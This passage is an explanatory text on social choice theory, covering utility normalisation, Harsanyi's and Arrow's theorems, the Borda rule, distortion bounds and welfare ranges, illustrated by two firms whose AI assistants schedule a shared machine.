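An evaluator can therefore calculate the product without a common unit, but must know how each firm would value having no agreement. The evaluator can sometimes find this out, for example by observing what happens when the two assistants can't communicate. In other cases this value is debatable, because if talks fail, the firms might fight over the machine or each use a slower machine of its own, and these outcomes could have quite different utilities.

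### Ways to create a common scale

Range normalisation sets each party's worst option to 0 and its best to 1, as in the original example. Variance normalisation divides each party's utilities by their standard deviation, so that every party's utilities are equally spread out. Both methods favour b in the example, but both depend on which options the evaluator lists.

Suppose someone adds a schedule d that deletes some of firm B's data. Firm A finds d as bad as schedule a, its worst, so its utility for d is 0. The table shows which schedule has the highest sum of utilities, depending on how bad d is for firm B.

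| Firm B's utility for d | Range normalisation | Variance normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| d is not on the list | b | b |
| −0.3 | c | b |
| −4 | c | c |

Neither firm would propose d, but when d gives firm B a utility of −4, firm B's range grows from 1 to 5, and range normalisation shrinks the difference between its utilities for a and c from 1 to 0.2. Firm B then has less influence over a choice that doesn't involve d. The evaluator can reduce this problem by fixing the list of realistic options before inferring any utilities, and by leaving out options that are worse for someone and no better for anyone than another option.

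Normalisation also assumes that every party has equal stakes. Both firms get a range of 1 even if the choice of schedule would barely affect firm A and schedule c could bankrupt firm B. This may be a reasonable way to give the firms equal influence, but it doesn't measure how much each would gain.

Another approach is to measure all gains in money. Suppose firm A would pay $60 to get schedule b instead of a, its worst schedule, and $100 to get c instead of a. Firm B would pay $500 to get b instead of c, its worst schedule, and $1,000 to get a instead of c. The totals are $1,000 for a, $560 for b and $100 for c, so a ranks first. Firm B may be willing to pay more because it has more at stake, or only because it has more money. If the firms can pay each other, this may not matter, because firm B can compensate firm A and leave both better off. If they can't, adding up dollars gives a richer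 party more influence.

Other units have similar problems. The evaluator could ask how many extra machine hours each firm would accept as compensation for a worse schedule, but a firm that already has plenty of hours would need more to make up for the same schedule. Using any common unit assumes that it is worth the same to everyone.

### Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave a reason to add utilities rather than multiply them. Suppose that each firm's preferences between gambles satisfy the conditions for expected utility, that the evaluator's do too, and that the evaluator is indifferent between two options whenever every firm is. Harsanyi proved that the evaluator must then rank options by a weighted sum of the firms' utilities. If the evaluator also prefers any option that is better for some firm and worse for none, all the weights are positive.

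These conditions rule out the Nash product. In the original example, outcomes a and c both have a product of 0. Tossing a coin between them gives each firm an expected utility of 0.5, for a product of 0.25. An evaluator who used the product would therefore prefer the coin toss to either outcome. This violates the independence condition, which requires an evaluator who is indifferent between two outcomes to be indifferent between either one and a gamble over them.

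The economist Peter Diamond thought this counted against Harsanyi's conditions. When two parties have equal claims to something that only one can have, tossing a coin seems fairer than just giving it to one of them. An evaluator who agrees has a reason to reject the independence condition for social choices, even while accepting it for each firm's own choices.

An evaluator who accepts all the conditions still has to choose the weights. Let firm A's weight be 1 and firm B's be s. The weighted sum is highest for c if s is below 0.8, for b if s is between 0.8 and 1.2, and for a if s is above 1.2. Equal weights (s = 1) have no clear meaning until the evaluator has put both firms' utilities on a common scale. If firm B's utilities were ten times as large, s = 0.1 would give the same ranking that s = 1 gives now.

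Amartya Sen, and later John Weymark, questioned whether the theorem concerns welfare. The utilities describe each firm's choices between gambles, and those choices depend on its attitude to risk as well as on how much it benefits. Suppose two firms benefit equally from every schedule, but firm A dislikes risk and firm B doesn't. Their utility functions will differ, and a weighted sum of them may not match the total benefit. To treat that sum as total welfare, the evaluator needs a further argument that these utilities measure how well off each firm is.

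### What rankings can and cannot determine

An evaluator who doesn't want to compare the firms' gains can make only Pareto comparisons. Schedules a, b and c are all better than d, because each is better for firm B and no worse for firm A. Schedule b is also better than tossing a coin between a and c, since firm A gets 0.6 instead of an expected 0.5 and firm B gets 0.5 either way. These conclusions hold on any scale. But Pareto comparisons don't rank a, b and c, the schedules the firms disagree about.

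In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method can reliably fill this gap using only the parties' rankings. With at least two parties and three options, no rule satisfies all of these conditions:

- It produces a complete and transitive ranking, whatever the parties' rankings are.
- It ranks x above y if every party does.
- How it ranks x and y depends only on how the parties rank those two.
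- No single party always gets its way.

Majority voting violates the transitivity requirement. If three firms rank the schedules a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b, two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a.

The Borda rule always gives a transitive ranking, but the order of two options can depend on whether a third is available. The rule scores each option by how often it beats a randomly chosen alternative. In the original example, the firms disagree about every pair, so each schedule wins half its comparisons. If we add a′, a slightly worse copy of a, firm A ranks the schedules c, b, a, a′ and firm B ranks them a, a′, b, c. Schedule a now wins 2/3 of its comparisons, b and c still win 1/2, and a′ wins 1/3. Adding a′ has moved a ahead of b, although neither firm has changed its preference between a and b.

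Evaluators can end up using the Borda rule without intending to. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens when developers train language models on many people's preferences. The standard method pools people's pairwise comparisons and fits a single logit model, as if everyone shared one utility function. If the developers know the true share of people who prefer each option in every pair, and the model can assign any utility to each option, the fitted utilities rank the options by their Borda scores.

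An evaluator who pooled the two firms' choices between a, b and c would get the same utility for all three. The model would fit the pooled data perfectly, but the firms would seem indifferent when they strongly disagree. Fitting each firm's utilities separately avoids this. Halpern and colleagues also warn about near-copies like a′, which are common when a language model generates the options.

In 1970, Sen replied that Arrow's framework leaves out information that people use to judge social welfare. He also showed that Arrow's impossibility result still holds if the evaluator knows how strongly each party feels (their cardinal utilities) but cannot compare those utilities between parties. The table shows what further information makes possible.

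| What the evaluator knows | What the evaluator can use |
|---|---|
| each party's ranking | Pareto comparisons |
| each party's gains over a disagreement point, in its own units | Nash product |
| how one party's gains compare with another's | sum |
| which party is worse off | smallest utility |

For example, the evaluator may be unable to compare the firms' gains but know that firm B is close to bankruptcy and firm A isn't. An evaluator who aims to help whoever is worst off can then prefer the schedule that is best for firm B. Finding the schedule with the highest total welfare would require comparing the gains.

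### How much welfare a ranking can miss

Suppose the evaluator accepts the sum as the right measure but knows only how the parties rank the options. The evaluator might then pick the wrong one. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, survey research on how much this can cost. The distortion of a rule is the highest possible value of

(total utility of the best option) / (total utility of the option the rule picks),

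over all utilities that fit the rankings. Without some limit on the utilities this ratio could be infinite, so researchers often assume that each party's utilities are at least 0 and add up to 1.

Suppose firm A prefers x to y and firm B prefers y to x. Firm A's utilities for x and y might be (1, 0) and firm B's (0.5, 0.5), where firm B's preference for y is too slight to show after rounding. Then x has a total utility of 1.5 and y has 0.5, so an evaluator who picks y gets a third of the welfare that x would give. Picking x carries the same risk, because firm A might be the nearly indifferent one. If the evaluator tosses a coin, the expected total is always 1, given that each firm's utilities sum to 1, and the better option's total is at most 1.5 times that.

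The possible loss grows with the number of options. Suppose two firms choose from m schedules and the evaluator picks firm A's favourite, which gives firm A a utility of at least 1/m. In the worst case, firm A gets exactly 1/m and firm B gets nothing, while another schedule would have given firm A the same 1/m and firm B a utility of 1. The total would then have been 1/m + 1 instead of 1/m, which is m + 1 times as much. This ratio is 3 for two schedules, as before, and 11 for ten.

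With many parties, the loss can be larger. Plurality voting picks the option that the most parties rank first. With n parties and m options, at least n/m parties rank the winner first, and each gets a utility of at least 1/m from it. The winner's total utility is therefore at least n/m², while no option's total can exceed n, so the distortion is at most m². The survey constructs a case showing that every rule that doesn't use chance has a distortion of at least roughly m(m − 2)/4. For ten options, the lowest distortion such a rule can achieve is therefore between about 20 and 100.

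The table lists the best results that any rule can achieve, under several assumptions.

| Assumption about the parties | What the rule knows | Does it use chance? | Lowest possible distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| utilities add up to 1 | rankings | no | grows like m² |
| utilities add up to 1 | rankings | yes | grows like √m |
| costs are distances | rankings | no | 3 |
| costs are distances | rankings | yes | between 2.113 and 2.125 |
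| costs are distances | vote shares for each pair | no | between 3.183 and 3.828 |

The √m result comes from Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022), in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*. Going from 4 options to 100 multiplies √m by 5 but m² by 625, so using chance helps a great deal when there are many options. Their rule first selects a small set of options that represents as many parties as possible. They point out that ignoring a large group's favourites can greatly reduce total welfare if that group feels strongly and everyone else is nearly indifferent. Representing every group therefore protects total welfare as well as fairness.

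They also measured the loss in Nash welfare and found a rule for which it grows only like log m, the best possible rate. This result doesn't require each party's utilities to add up to 1, because multiplying one party's utilities by a constant doesn't change the ratio that measures the loss. It does still require the utilities to have a meaningful zero.

The last three rows of the table assume that parties and options have positions in some space, and that an option is worse for a party the further away it is. *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (Lin and Wang, 2026) reports these bounds and proves both ends of the range in the last row. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives a slightly weaker upper limit of 2.137 for rules that use rankings and chance. It also reports that following a randomly chosen party has a distortion of 3 − 2/n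 for n parties, which is 2 when there are two.

These bounds are much lower, and they don't grow with the number of options, but the assumption behind them is strong. If firm A is very close to both x and y, then x and y must be close to each other, so firm B can't strongly prefer either. This is somewhat plausible for voters choosing between politicians. But on the shared machine, two slots might both suit firm A perfectly while only one meets firm B's deadline. An evaluator shouldn't rely on a bound of 3 for the machine without evidence that the firms' preferences have this structure.

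Asking about strength of preference reduces the possible loss. According to Ebadian and colleagues, earlier researchers showed that a ranking plus about (log m)² questions per party about the utility of particular options is enough to keep the loss below a fixed limit, however many options there are. *Beyond the worst case* (2023) proves that any rule that doesn't use chance needs at least about log m such questions per party. With a few parties, this isn't many questions, so an evaluator has little reason to settle for rankings if the parties can answer reliably.

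Inconsistent choices can help too, because in the logit model a party switches more often between options that it values similarly. If firm B picks y over x 55% of the time and firm A picks x over y 99% of the time, firm A probably has the stronger preference, assuming both firms choose equally reliably. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that when each person makes just one comparison, every method falls short of the best achievable welfare by a factor of roughly β/2 in some cases, where β measures how reliably people choose the option with the higher utility. The loss grows with β because more reliable choices reveal less about how strongly people feel.

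### Reporting welfare as a range

Since no scale is clearly correct, an evaluator should calculate welfare on every scale that seems defensible and report which comparisons hold on all of them. With two parties and a weighted sum, this means choosing a range for s. Suppose the evaluator can defend any value from 0.5 to 2. Each of the three schedules has the highest sum somewhere in that range, but they aren't equally risky.

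| Schedule | Highest sum when | Largest shortfall from the best, for s from 0.5 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | s > 1.2 | 50% |
| b | 0.8 < s < 1.2 | 20% |
| c | s < 0.8 | 50% |

In these percentages, each firm's worst schedule counts as zero. An evaluator could recommend b because it can't be far from the best, while making clear that it may not be the best.

The same method applies to the assistants' behaviour on the machine. Suppose each firm's utility is proportional to the number of jobs it finishes, and let s be the value of one of firm B's jobs relative to one of firm A's. The table compares the average results per slot for four patterns of behaviour.

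| Comparison | Holds when |
|---|---|
| both yielding is better than both claiming | always |
| both yielding is better than taking turns to claim | always |
| both yielding is better than A always claiming while B yields | s > 2/3 |
| taking turns is better than A always claiming while B yields | s > 1 |
| A always claiming while B yields is better than both claiming | s < 4 |

If s could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2, the evaluator can report that mutual yielding beats both mutual claiming and taking turns, and that the one-sided arrangement has a higher weighted sum than mutual claiming, though it leaves firm B worse off. Whether mutual yielding beats the one-sided arrangement depends on s. The evaluator could settle this without knowing s exactly, given evidence that firm B's jobs are worth at least 70% as much as firm A's.
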